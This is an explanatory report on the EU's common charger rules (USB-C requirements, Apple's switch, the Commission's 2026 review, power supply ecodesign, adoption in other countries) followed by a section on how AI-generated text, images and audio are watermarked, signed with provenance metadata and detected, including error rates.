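The Commission told companies that they do not need an independent body to assess whether their devices meet the charging requirements. Companies had asked because the charging standards are not harmonised standards. For some other requirements in the Radio Equipment Directive, such as efficient use of radio frequencies, a manufacturer may assess itself only if it follows harmonised standards. Under the charging rules, the manufacturer must keep technical records that prove compliance, but it need not list the USB standards on the declaration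 it signs for the device.

The legislators specified that national authorities may investigate a breach of the charging rules even if the device is safe. Otherwise, a company might have argued that such investigations covered only dangerous products. Authorities can require a manufacturer to correct a fault, withdraw a device from sale or recall it. They can also act over a missing label or a shop's failure to offer the device without a charger.

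The directive sets no fines. Each member state decides on penalties, so the same breach can cost a company more in one country than in another. Parliament had wanted the EU to help fund inspections during the first five years, partly because it feared an increase in substandard chargers, but the final law contains no such commitment.

The rules apply to each device, not each model. A phone with a different socket that reached the EU market before 28 December 2024 can stay on sale until stocks run out. Another phone of the same model that reaches the market on or after that date must have USB-C.

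### Whether the rule removes or creates trade barriers

The EU adopted the directive under its power to keep trade flowing between member states. In the preamble, the legislators argued that without common rules, national laws on chargers might diverge, and companies might have to repackage the same phone for different countries. They were mainly warning about future conflicts, since they named no conflicting national laws on charging ports.

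French law required phones to come with earphones, so when Apple stopped including them in 2020, it sold the iPhone 12 in France in a second box that also held a pair. National rules on chargers could have caused the same inconvenience on a larger scale.

The directive could be a trade barrier for companies outside the EU, because they must change products that they can sell freely elsewhere. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, members must base product rules on performance rather than design "wherever appropriate". A law that specifies a socket is therefore open to challenge, though the EU can reply that a performance rule would not have produced a common connector.

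In its impact assessment, the Commission relied mainly on the agreement's presumption in favour of rules based on international standards. Another country may try to rebut this presumption, which covers only rules that pursue aims listed in the agreement. Those aims include protecting the environment but not consumer convenience.

That makes the connector rule harder to defend by itself than together with unbundling, which accounted for nearly all the forecast reduction in waste. The EU's position is still fairly strong, because USB-C was an international standard that companies worldwide already used, and foreign manufacturers had to meet the same requirements as European ones.

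## What happened after the rule took effect, 2023 to 2026

Apple announced its first iPhones with a USB-C port, the iPhone 15 range, on 12 September 2023, more than fifteen months before EU law required one. It sold them with USB-C worldwide. The charging case of the AirPods Pro earbuds switched to USB-C at the same time. Apple's other earbuds and headphones followed in September 2024, and its wireless mouse, keyboard and trackpad a month later.

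When the rule took effect at the end of December 2024, Apple removed its last Lightning iPhones, the iPhone 14, the 14 Plus and the third-generation SE, from its online stores in the EU. It kept selling them in most other countries until February 2025, when it discontinued them. Since then, every iPhone in Apple's range has had USB-C.

The law covers charging but not data transfer, so iPhones with the new port still differed in data speed. The iPhone 15 transferred files at up to 480 megabits a second, no faster than the Lightning iPhones before it. The more expensive iPhone 15 Pro, with a port of the same shape, could reach 10 gigabits a second, about twenty times as fast.

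### Whether the law caused Apple's switch

On 25 October 2022, the day after the Council approved the directive, Apple's head of marketing, Greg Joswiak, said at a conference that the company had no choice but to comply. A year later, Apple announced the iPhone 15, calling USB-C "a universally accepted standard" without mentioning the law. Both statements suited Apple at the time, since it still objected to the rule in 2022 and was marketing a new phone in 2023.

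Apple's other products are better evidence. Apple had used USB-C in its laptops since 2015, and it put the port on the iPad Pro in 2018, the iPad Air in 2020 and the iPad mini in 2021, all announced before the Commission published its proposal. The basic iPad switched in October 2022, after Parliament had voted for the law. Apple was clearly moving away from Lightning on tablets without being forced to.

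Apple kept Lightning on the iPhone for four more generations after releasing the first USB-C iPad. USB-C had less to offer on a phone, because people mostly use a phone's port for charging, while they also connect tablets to monitors and external drives, which benefit from a faster port. The iPhone also had many more users than the iPad, so its accessories probably brought in more royalties.

The timing also suggests that Apple switched to USB-C because of the law. Apple usually keeps an iPhone on sale for two or three years. If the iPhone 15 had used Lightning, Apple could have supplied it to the EU for only fifteen months. A company preparing for the December 2024 deadline would therefore have changed the port in 2023, or in September 2024 at the latest.

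Apple changed the port everywhere, although the law applied only in the EU. It already varies the iPhone by country, and since 2022 it has sold American models without a SIM card slot. It could have kept Lightning outside Europe, but it would have had to make two versions of the phone and of many accessories. Apple's choice not to do so suggests that it no longer considered Lightning worth much extra trouble.

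The iPhone most likely switched to USB-C when it did because of the law. Without the law it might never have switched, since Apple could have kept Lightning until it was ready to remove the socket altogether. No one outside Apple knows how many years earlier the law made the switch happen. This matters for judging the Commission's 2021 forecasts, which covered 2024 to 2030. If Apple would have switched in 2027 anyway, the iPhone's port can be attributed to the law in only three of those seven years.

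### Laptops and missing chargers

Laptops came under the rules on 28 April 2026. Many already charged through USB-C, so much of the new work fell on shops, which must now offer every covered laptop without a charger. Salvador (2026) points out in *EU laptop charger rules make power ratings part of the sales decision* that a laptop often comes in several configurations with almost identical names. Retailers therefore have to record the box contents and power requirement for each item number.

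Apple went further than the law required before the laptop rules began. The directive would have let it sell versions with and without a charger side by side, but in October 2025 it released a 14-inch MacBook Pro that came without one in the EU and Britain. It had also left the charger out of the iPad mini a year earlier in several European countries, including France, Germany and the UK, according to MacRumors' *UK Considers Adopting USB-C as Common Charging Standard* (2024).

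These choices fit one of the boldest assumptions behind the 2021 forecasts, that companies would find it simpler to sell every device without a charger than to stock versions with and without one. But Apple had already stopped including chargers with its phones in 2020, so its choices are a poor guide to what other manufacturers will do.

There is little public evidence on whether the rest of the industry has complied. The Commission's first report on the rules, dated 30 June 2026 and about six months late, is about which devices to add to the list. It gives no inspection results for phones, laptops or any other device already on it.

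### Which devices the Commission wants to add

The European Commission started with every kind of product under the Radio Equipment Directive that has a rechargeable battery and can charge by wire. It then kept the categories that had significant sales that were steady or growing, included a fair share of models with a radio, and seemed to have no technical barrier to a common charger. It excluded most smart household appliances because they run on mains power, and smart clothing because few people buy it. Nine categories were left: virtual- and augmented-reality headsets, personal drones, videogame controllers, smartwatches, fitness trackers, smart glasses, wristbands, electric toothbrushes and remote-controlled toys.

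For these, the Commission relied on a study of 169 models from 2023. The table gives the study's counts, with the four kinds of wearable device combined. The percentages are recalculated from the counts because some of the percentages in the Commission's report are wrong.

| Device | Models | USB-C port | USB PD | Sold with a charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearables | 63 | 4 (6%) | 7 (11%) | 3 (5%) |
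| Headsets | 20 | 8 (40%) | 3 (15%) | 7 (35%) or 13 (65%) |
| Drones | 17 | 11 (65%) | 1 (6%) | 1 (6%) |
| Videogame controllers | 23 | 18 (78%) | 1 (4%) | 2 (9%) |
| Remote-controlled toys | 31 | 0 | 0 | 6 (19%) |
| Electric toothbrushes | 15 | 1 (7%) | 0 | 10 (67%) |

The Commission reported that 65% of controllers had USB-C and 19% of toothbrushes came with a charger. For headsets that came with a charger, it gave a count of 7 and a share of 65%, which cannot both be right. The Commission also wrote that most headsets come with a charger, so the true count is probably 13.

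The sample has two larger weaknesses. It tallies models, not sales, so an obscure fitness tracker counts as much as a best-selling watch. It also dates from before the rules applied to any device, so it cannot show what manufacturers did afterwards. The Commission thinks USB-C has spread further since then, citing recent conversations with industry for wearables, but it has no newer count.

It rejected toothbrushes because people use and charge them in wet places. The pins in a USB-C socket sit close together, and water between them can cause a short circuit. Manufacturers told the Commission that USB-C sockets had consistently failed their safety and performance tests.

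The reasons for leaving out remote-controlled toys are less convincing. The Commission found no specific technical barrier to USB-C, but wrote that safety standards require toys to come with a charger and have particular technical characteristics. The report does not explain why only 6 of the 31 toys in the Commission's own sample came with a charger, though all had a charging cable.

The Commission concluded that the other seven categories could be added to the list. It made an exception for controllers that attach to a handheld console, such as the Nintendo Switch's Joy-Cons, because the rules already cover the console.

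A smartwatch's USB-C socket could go on its charging pad instead of the watch, much as the law already lets earbuds have theirs on the case. About half of the wearables in the sample came with a pad, case or box that had a fixed cable, and those would have to change. This would be easier for manufacturers than fitting a socket into a watch, but it would help owners less than the phone rule does, because someone who left the pad at home still could not charge the watch with a borrowed phone cable.

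Drones may also be harder to adapt than the report suggests. At least one drone in the sample charged at up to 52.8 volts, above USB PD's maximum of 48. A manufacturer could raise the voltage inside the drone, but that takes extra parts.

### More waste from wearables

The study also forecast what would happen if the rules covered these devices. The figures below are yearly averages for 2026 to 2035, compared with no change in the law. The totals are sums of the rows.

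| Device | E-waste (tonnes) | Emissions (thousand tonnes CO2) | Consumer spending (€ million) | Manufacturers' costs (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headsets | −85 | −10 | −23 | +10 |
| Drones | −2 | −0.3 | −2 | −1 |
| Videogame controllers | +3 | −0.5 | −1 | +1 |
| Wearables | +116 | +8 | −52 | +23 |
| Total | +32 | −2.8 | −78 | +33 |

Extending the rules to all the proposed devices would therefore slightly increase electronic waste. The Commission does not give this total. It says the environmental effect is positive for every category except wearables, but its table also shows slightly more waste from controllers.

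The pattern resembles the 2021 forecasts that unbundling chargers would reduce waste, while a new connector alone would increase it. Most headsets seem to come with a charger that sellers could leave out. Only 3 of the 63 wearables came with one, so sellers have almost no chargers to remove, and redesigned pads and cases would use more material.

Without wearables, the extension would cut waste by 84 tonnes a year, save consumers €26 million and cost manufacturers €10 million. Including wearables would triple consumers' savings to €78 million, but waste would rise instead of falling. The Commission could reasonably decide that convenience and lower spending justify 116 tonnes of waste, though it would then struggle to present the extension as an environmental measure.

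The Commission estimates that all these effects are less than 1.5% of the totals for a market that also includes phones, tablets, cameras, headphones and separately sold chargers. It may even have overstated the number of devices involved. The report lists a market of 63.1 million units for the proposed categories, but its sales figures for 2022 add up to only about 33 million, including 26 million wearables.

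The Commission also gave two reasons that do not depend on the forecast. Unless these devices are added to the list, manufacturers could return to their own connectors. Also, a drone with a USB-C socket does not currently have to follow the USB specifications, so it may not charge properly from another company's charger. The Commission had found that such charging problems were common among owners of these devices. Adding the devices to the list would make the specifications compulsory.

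The first of these reasons is weaker than it was for phones. The study found that manufacturers of these devices used their own connectors because of size, water or safety rules, "rather than for commercial reasons". These manufacturers have no equivalent of Apple's Lightning royalties for a law to overcome. When the obstacle is engineering, a manufacturer may know better than the Commission whether USB-C is suitable.

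The Commission has to adopt a delegated act to add the seven categories, since the report alone does not change the law. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted one.

In *Civil society and business urge EU to harmonise electric bicycle chargers*, the European Environmental Bureau and 18 other organisations ask the EU to go further and mandate a charging plug for electric bicycles, citing the rules for portable devices and electric cars as models. They argue that owners have had to give up working bicycles because the right charger was no longer on sale. Losing a working bicycle is worse than accumulating spare cables, but bicycle chargers would need a separate law and probably a different plug.

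### Whether waste has fallen

The Commission's 2026 report gives no measured reduction in waste for the devices already on the list, so it does not confirm the forecast of 980 tonnes a year.

A reduction of 980 tonnes would be hard to find in official statistics. It is about 0.01% of the EU's electronic waste, which governments report in six broad categories, none of them specific to chargers. Much of the reduction would also come late, because people keep chargers for years.

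Sales would show an effect sooner. Researchers could compare how many charging blocks companies put in boxes, and how many blocks people buy separately, before and after December 2024. This would test the most important assumption in the 2021 forecasts, that 57 of every 100 people who get a phone without a block go on to buy one. The natural place for these figures would be the Commission's report on unbundling, which the directive requires by 28 December 2026.

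Even a clear fall in charger sales would not be entirely due to the law, since Apple stopped putting chargers in iPhone boxes in October 2020 and Samsung did the same with a new phone in January 2021. The law's effect is limited to companies that would otherwise have kept including chargers or brought them back.

Selling devices without chargers can also lead people to buy worse ones. Hungary's consumer protection authority, NATCP (2026), tested 92 types of USB charger in the first part of a campaign that year, and 74 of them (80%) failed on safety. Inspectors usually look for suspect products, so the failure rate among all chargers on sale is probably lower. The failure rate in testing was 85% in 2023, before the EU rules began, then 92% in 2024 and 87% in 2025. These figures show a risk in telling people to buy their own chargers, though they do not suggest that the law has made chargers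 more dangerous.

### Power supplies from December 2028

A separate law will cover the charging block, which the Common Charger Directive mostly does not regulate. The European Commission adopted *Commission Regulation (EU) 2025/2052* (2025) on 13 October 2025. It sets ecodesign requirements (rules on the energy and material a product uses) for external power supplies, wireless chargers, chargers for loose batteries and USB-C cables. Most of the regulation applies from 14 December 2028, according to a memorandum by the UK's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (2026).

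The regulation requires chargers for radio equipment to have a USB-C port, a detachable cable and power markings. Chargers and cables must also meet the USB-C standards. Common chargers will carry a new EU logo.

The regulation also requires power supplies for products without a radio to become common chargers. Exemptions include power supplies for wet places, vacuum cleaners, toys, and some power tools and audio equipment.

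A Wi-Fi router's power supply, for example, often has a fixed cable ending in a round plug. From December 2028, a new one would need a USB-C port and a separate cable. The regulation applies to the power supply, so the router itself could keep its round socket, but its maker would have less reason to do so. The Commission assumes that the regulation will indirectly encourage manufacturers to use USB-C in more devices.

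According to heise online's *From 2028*, about half of the power supplies sold in the EU were already set to become interoperable because of the directive, and the regulation should add another 35 to 40% of the market. People in the EU buy more than 400 million power supplies a year.

Under the efficiency rules, a power supply of more than 10 watts will have to meet a minimum efficiency when it delivers only a tenth of its rated power, such as when a 100-watt charger tops up a nearly full laptop battery. Many power supplies waste a larger share of electricity at such low loads.

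The Commission expects that by 2035 the regulation will cut power supplies' lifetime energy use by about 3%, their greenhouse gas emissions by 9% and other pollutants by 13%. EUbusiness' *Brussels to boost energy efficiency of phone chargers* (2025) puts the expected consumer saving at about €100 million a year, which works out to 25 cents each across 400 million power supplies.

The regulation brings the EU closer to the ecodesign approach that the environmental group ECOS proposed in 2020, though the Commission exempted vacuum cleaners, which ECOS had wanted to include. It also standardises the socket on the charging block. Phone makers had preferred this to a common socket on the phone, but the EU will now require both.

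The EU's measures take effect in an awkward order. The EU has encouraged people to buy devices without chargers since December 2024, but the rules that would make it easier to buy a suitable charger start four years later. Until then, shops can sell chargers with only the older USB-A socket or with a permanently attached cable.

### Has the rule frozen innovation?

Manufacturers had warned that a compulsory connector would stop companies from developing a better one. By late 2026 the rule had been law for four years and had applied to phones for two.

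USB PD, the usual example of progress since then, is weaker evidence than it seems. The USB Implementers Forum published the increase in its maximum power from 100 to 240 watts, more than any phone needs, in May 2021, four months before the Commission proposed the directive. The forum's 2025 update to USB PD was useful but modest. The European Commission describes it as consolidating support for 240 watts and for adjustable voltage.

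Rival fast-charging protocols still exist because the law permits them alongside USB PD. In 2021 Huawei, Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi released the Universal Fast Charging Specification, a shared Chinese protocol that delivers up to 200 watts. The Commission's study found a Huawei charger that supported both this protocol and USB PD, but no devices in its EU sample that used the Chinese protocol. The sample contained no phones, and most of its devices need little power, so it can't be used to judge whether the EU rule has discouraged such protocols.

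Triggs (2026) reports in *The fast-charging wars are over. Now it's time to fix USB-C* that the race between phone makers to offer faster charging has slowed. The power of the fastest-charging phones had levelled off over the previous two or three generations. USB PD had taken years to catch up with the makers' own protocols, but Triggs considered it good enough by 2026 for the industry to settle on it.

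The EU rule is unlikely to have caused this. It sets no upper limit on charging power, and Chinese companies compete on charging speed mainly in China, where the rule does not apply. More power also heats the battery, and few people will pay much to cut a few more minutes from a half-hour charge.

The slow arrival of USB PD does support one of the industry's arguments. Individual companies offered fast charging well before the shared standard could match their speeds. If the EU had required USB PD and banned everything else, phones in Europe would have charged more slowly for several years. The legislators avoided this by requiring USB PD only as a minimum.

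Phone makers could not add a second connector as easily as a second charging protocol. A phone can support two protocols through one port, since the difference is mostly in its electronics, but a second port takes up space. The connector requirement is therefore the more serious test of the industry's warning.

No large phone maker appears to have launched a better connector outside the EU, or on a product the rule does not cover, while leaving it off its European phones. A company might do this if the rule were holding such a connector back. But a company that expects to be shut out of the EU may never start work on a new connector, and nobody would see that loss. The absence of a successor by 2026 is therefore what one would expect whether or not the rule did harm.

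There is less need for a new connector than there was in 2012 or 2014, because USB-C lacks micro-USB's obvious faults and engineers have improved it without changing its shape. Its top data speed rose from 10 gigabits a second in 2014 to 80 in 2022.

The rule may first cause trouble for very thin phones. A Lightning plug is 1.5 mm thick and a USB-C plug about 2.4 mm, and the socket around it is thicker still. Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold7, a folding phone from 2025, is 4.2 mm thick when open and has a USB-C port. A much thinner phone might not have room for one. To sell it in the EU, its maker would have to make it thicker at the port or remove wired charging.

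The EU has not chosen a technology for wireless charging, which makes it a partial comparison. Heise online's *Goodbye tangled cables* explains that the directive leaves room for later rules on wireless systems such as Qi, the most common one. In a Qi charger, a coil in the pad passes energy to a coil in the phone. If the coils do not line up, the phone charges slowly and the pad wastes energy as heat.

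In 2020 Apple added a ring of magnets, called MagSafe, to the iPhone 12 to hold the charging coils in place. After the design had worked for its own customers, Apple shared it with the Wireless Power Consortium, the industry body behind the Qi charging standard. The consortium based a new version, Qi2, on it in 2023, and the rest of the industry adopted the design. In 2025 the consortium raised the maximum power from 15 to 25 watts.

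A company cannot do this with a new charging socket in the EU unless the device also has a USB-C port. But the iPhone 12 also worked with ordinary Qi chargers, so even a law that required Qi as a minimum would have allowed MagSafe. Apple may also have shared its design partly because the EU was considering rules on wireless charging. Still, the example shows that Apple, which kept control of Lightning to the end, was willing to share a charging design when no law yet required it.

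For most people, the remaining problem with USB-C is that a charger may support USB PD but lack the optional mode a phone needs to charge at full speed. These modes include one for more than 100 watts and another that lets a phone adjust the voltage in small steps. When Triggs's website, Android Authority, asked its readers whether USB-C fast charging was still a headache, 37% of the 965 respondents said yes and 44% said it seemed to work. Another 15% said they avoided the problem by staying with one company's products. Readers of a phone website know more about charging than most people, but may also have more devices to charge.

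### Great Britain and the countries that copied the rule

The EU's charger rule applies in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, the UK's post-Brexit agreement with the EU on trade there, but not in the rest of the UK. In October 2024 the UK government asked, in *Common charger for electrical devices*, whether it should introduce similar requirements across the whole country. It sought views on all the main parts of the EU rule, including USB-C, fast charging, unbundling and labels.

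By then the switch to USB-C had already reached Britain. MacRumors reported that the government acknowledged many manufacturers had adopted USB-C for the British market to avoid complicating their supply chains. Kate Dearden, a business minister, made a similar point in a December 2025 answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Electrical Goods* (2025).

In October 2026 the UK government decided not to legislate for Great Britain. It had received 104 responses, with 86% wanting any rules to match the EU's and 35% thinking rules were unnecessary. These answers are compatible, because a company that already makes USB-C phones for the EU gains little from a British law, but one that differed from the EU's would cost it money.

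Britain is a poor example of a market that reached USB-C without a mandate, because its phones come from companies that have to meet the EU rule. British buyers got the iPhone's new port at the same time as everyone else, and their government did not have to write a law, inspect products or argue with Apple.

Shops in Britain, however, do not have to offer phones without a charger or show the EU's charging label. Some companies do so anyway, as Apple did with the iPad mini, but they can stop. The British government has also given up some influence. If the EU replaces USB-C, manufacturers will probably change the port in Britain too, whatever British buyers or officials think.

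Other countries adopted the rule or planned to. Saudi Arabia required USB-C on phones and other small devices from January 2025 and on laptops from April 2026, almost the same dates as the EU. Indian officials and manufacturers agreed in November 2022 to move to USB-C in stages, and India's standards body then adopted the international USB-C standard as a national one, without making it compulsory. According to press reports in 2024, the government planned to require the port on phones and tablets from June 2025 and on laptops from the end of 2026.

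Unlike Britain, India had a reason to make its own rule. Many Indians use cheap basic phones, often from companies that sell nothing in Europe, so the EU's rule affects these phones less. But a more expensive port also matters most for such phones. In 2022 Indian officials considered a separate common charger for them, partly because USB-C could raise their price.

Once Apple had changed the iPhone, other countries could copy the EU's rule without making the largest manufacturers redesign anything. But as more countries name USB-C in their laws, a company with a better connector will have to persuade more governments to change them. Those governments may cite different editions of the standard or take different lengths of time to act. Until the last large market had changed its law, a manufacturer that wanted one design for the whole world would have to keep USB-C.

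## How AI-generated content is marked and detected, 2022 to 2026

AI companies mark what their systems produce so that software can recognise it later, even when people cannot. They use watermarks built into the content, signed metadata attached to a file, and their own records of their systems' output. They have no single technique, whereas most phone makers already used USB-C when the EU required it.

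Unlike these methods, AI detection software such as Pangram relies on habits of phrasing rather than a hidden signal. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) mentions AI models' frequent use of the word "quietly" as an example. Some people write that way too, and these detectors usually can't show which company's system was involved. A mark is stronger evidence, but only if a company added one and it is still there.

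### A pattern in the choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Often several tokens would fit, as "grey" and "overcast" both do after "The weather today was cold and". A text watermark uses the choice among such tokens to leave a pattern in the text.

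The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a watermark of this general kind in 2022. The method of favouring certain words, which much later research builds on, comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It has four steps:

1. The program takes the token just written and turns it into a number by a fixed rule.
2. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens, in a way that looks random.
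3. It raises the model's scores for the favoured tokens and picks the next token as usual.
4. It repeats the process, with a new list of favoured tokens each time.

The list keeps changing, so the same words do not come up too often. A detector that has the rule can, without access to the model, recreate the list at every position and count the favoured tokens in the text.

In their main test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised the scores of favoured tokens enough to make each about 7.4 times as likely relative to unfavoured ones. The increase has a large effect when many tokens fit equally well, but very little when only one does. After "Barack", the model will almost always write "Obama", whichever list the name is on. A simpler version of the method, which banned unfavoured tokens, would have blocked the name about half the time.

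### Testing a text for the pattern

The detector compares the number of favoured tokens with the number that chance would produce:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of favoured tokens among them, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on each favoured list. Someone writing without the lists will use about γT favoured tokens. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, which is how far the count usually differs from γT by chance. z is the number of standard deviations between the actual count and the expected one.

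If a watermark favours half the vocabulary at each token, an unmarked text of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, should contain about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A text with 130 favoured tokens has a z-score of 30 divided by 7.1, or about 4.2. A detector that flagged texts at or above that score would wrongly flag about one in 90,000 human texts.

In the next table, the share of favoured tokens stays at 65% and only the length of the text changes. The odds are approximate, especially for the shortest text.

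| Tokens | Favoured tokens | z | Chance of scoring this high without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 1.9 | 1 in 35 |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | 1 in a billion |

A watermark that is almost certain in a page of text can therefore be impossible to confirm in a short social media post.

The formula assumes that each token provides new evidence, which may not hold when text repeats. If "Obama" happens to be favoured after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the full name forty times would gain forty favoured tokens from a single coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

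The researchers tested the method on about 500 passages of 200 tokens, which a small open model wrote as continuations of news-style text. With the detection threshold set at z = 4, which wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts, the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. Most of those it missed had left the model little choice of words, often because it was reproducing something from memory. The detector caught every passage in the three quarters of the sample where the model had the most choice.

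### Text watermarks in chatbots

In 2024 Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature*. The program chooses each token by a kind of tournament. It draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities and pairs them off. In each round, a secret key gives every candidate a value that looks random, and the candidate with the higher value in each pair advances, until one remains and the program writes it.

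A word the model would almost never choose is unlikely to enter the tournament. In the version designed to protect quality, each word also keeps its original probability overall, and the key only replaces the usual source of randomness.

To check a text, the detector recalculates the values and averages them. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on the blog of an Oxford research group, gives the test for values that are either 0 or 1:

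z = (g − ½) / √(1 / (4mn))

Here g is the average value, m is the number of rounds and n is the number of tokens. With one round, the formula is the same as the earlier one with half the vocabulary favoured. More rounds give more values to average, so the detector can pick up a fainter pattern. With 30 rounds and 200 tokens, an average of 52.7% would be as unusual as 65% was before.

Google put SynthID-Text into the Gemini website and app, the first commercial use of a text watermark according to *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024). Google DeepMind had tested it on nearly 20 million Gemini responses. Users gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings at about the same rate with and without the watermark, and people who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. A test this large would probably have revealed any loss of quality that ordinary users cared about,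 though ratings could miss a subtle effect.

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* also describes a way to test for a watermark without the key, by analysing many of a model's answers. The test detected the watermark in an open Google model with SynthID-Text switched on. It found none in answers that Gemini 1.5 Flash gave through Google's service for developers, which matched Google's account of where it used the technique. Outsiders might use such a test to check a company's claim that it marks its output, but it would not tell them whether a particular essay came from that company.

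More companies added text watermarks in 2026 as an EU duty to mark AI-generated content took effect, InfoQ reported in *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026). Anthropic has added a version of SynthID-Text to 19 models, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, and applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it by region. OpenAI developed its own method, textGrain, and turns it on by default only for users in the EU.

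### How often text detectors are wrong

OpenAI's results show that detection is much harder in everyday use than in the 2023 experiment. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where there are fewer ways to say the same thing. When a quarter of the words were changed, it found only 17% of watermarks.

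OpenAI's detector missed more passages of the same length than the one in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' 2023 test, even though OpenAI let it wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked texts, a far higher rate than theirs. The experiments are not directly comparable, but there are two likely reasons for the gap. The 2023 test pushed the model strongly towards favoured words, while a company selling a chatbot will accept less effect on the chatbot's writing. Newer models also often give one next word a much higher probability than the rest, which leaves fewer places where a watermark can change the choice of word.

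A false-alarm rate of 1% means 10,000 mistakes in a million human texts. If a school checked 1,000 passages of 200 tokens, ten of them watermarked, the detector would find about eight of the ten and wrongly flag about ten others, so more than half of the accused pupils would be innocent. OpenAI cited the risk of both missed watermarks and false alarms when it limited the detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

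Copying and pasting a text does not affect the watermark, because the pattern is in the words. Light editing weakens it, and a short excerpt, a thorough rewrite or a translation may leave too little to detect. Computer code and factual passages have a weaker watermark from the start, because fewer words can be varied without the risk of breaking the program or making a sentence false.

Correctly detecting a watermark can still mislead readers about whose ideas a text expresses, because the watermark indicates only that a model chose many of the words. If someone writes an article in Polish and asks Claude to translate it into English, the English version carries a watermark because Claude chose every word. If Claude only corrects the spelling in an English article, there may be no watermark to detect.

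### Watermarks in images, video and sound

A picture has far more room for a watermark than a short text does. It may have millions of pixels, and software can change each one slightly without anyone noticing, whereas a 200-token passage has at most 200 token choices to adjust.

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Google uses to mark all its AI-generated images. One neural network, the encoder, adds a faint pattern to a finished image, so Google can use it with any image model. Another, the decoder, looks for the pattern. Marking is meant to add less than 10% to the time it takes to generate an image.

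The watermark can also carry a short hidden message, such as which model made the image. A stronger pattern survives more handling but is easier to see, and a longer message is harder to recover from a damaged image. Gowal and colleagues relied mainly on human judges to check for visible flaws because they found automatic quality measures unreliable.

Image watermarks are meant to survive compression, cropping, filters and screenshots. In Google's tests, a version of SynthID for partner companies detected 99.72% of marked images after the most damaging changes tested, while wrongly flagging one unmarked image in a thousand. The next best method detected 83.37% (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Heavy editing can still make a watermark undetectable, and Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security against deliberate attacks is impossible.

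People ask Google to check about a million files a day. If none of them carried a watermark, even this low rate of one false alarm per thousand files would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. Google's documentation for its public detector gives no error rate, so the real number may be higher or lower.

SynthID works similarly for video, where it marks the pixels, and for audio, where it slightly alters the frequencies. For both, the detector indicates which segments carry the watermark. This helps when a recording is mostly genuine but has a few artificial seconds added. By May 2026, Google said it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio.

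Researchers outside Google have had trouble testing its watermarks. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) points out that Google's detectors then gave only a yes or no, without a score showing how close a file was to the threshold. To measure how well the text watermark held up, the researchers had to run Google's open-source version on one of its open models.

### Signed provenance metadata

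Provenance metadata is a record attached to a file without changing the content itself. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main format as an open specification. Companies call these records Content Credentials.

When an AI system makes an image, its software records which company and model produced it, and when. It then calculates a short code, called a hash, from the image data. Altering the image would change the hash. The company signs the hash and the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether it or the image has changed since.

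Only the signer can make the signature, but anyone can check it. Checking it involves no statistics, so a valid signature is much stronger evidence than a high z-score. It also gives more detail. OpenAI's checking service for developers returns the issuer, the model and the time the image was made. Camera makers and photo-editing programs use the same format, so it can also help show that a photograph came from a camera, which an AI watermark cannot do.

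The record is easy to lose, however. A screenshot copies the picture without the metadata. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that converting a file, resizing it, or uploading it to a website and downloading it again can also remove or break the record. Text copied from a chat window cannot carry such a record. A file without metadata might have come from a camera, an old scanner or an AI system, so a missing record is almost no help in identifying the source.

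OpenAI began adding Content Credentials metadata to images in 2024. Since May 2026 it has also added a SynthID watermark, which can survive when the metadata is lost. In July it added SynthID to audio. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text and adds Content Credentials to image files.

Using both methods reduces accidental loss but does not remove every weakness. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, found that no method met all the requirements it examined. A text watermark that survives editing also survives edits that change the meaning, so a company could be blamed for words its model never wrote. A signature exposes such edits, but it is easy to remove, and the remaining watermark cannot show that the text has been altered.

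### Records kept by AI companies

A company can also recognise its own output without adding anything to it. It stores a copy of what its system produces, or a shorter code calculated from it called a fingerprint, and later compares a suspect text or file with these records. This does not affect the quality of the output, and there is no mark for other software to remove.

An exact fingerprint, like the hash in signed metadata, changes if someone alters a single letter or pixel. A looser one, similar to those used in reverse image search, can still match a compressed or slightly edited copy, but the more change it tolerates, the more often it will match unrelated content.

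Only the company that holds the records can search them. Full logs would also contain a lot of private writing, which makes them riskier to keep than a watermarking key. Puccetti recommends logging mainly to supplement other methods. He sees a particular use for it in education, where pupils could use an AI system whose logs their tutors can read. The tutor would know which system to check and the pupils would know that someone is keeping records, unlike with an anonymous text on the internet.

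### Models that people run themselves

All these methods depend on the software around a model. When someone uses ChatGPT, OpenAI runs the model on its own computers and can add a mark before the answer reaches the user. When a company releases an open-weight model, people can download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run the model on their own machines. They then control the software that picks the words, saves the image or keeps the logs, and can leave out the marking.

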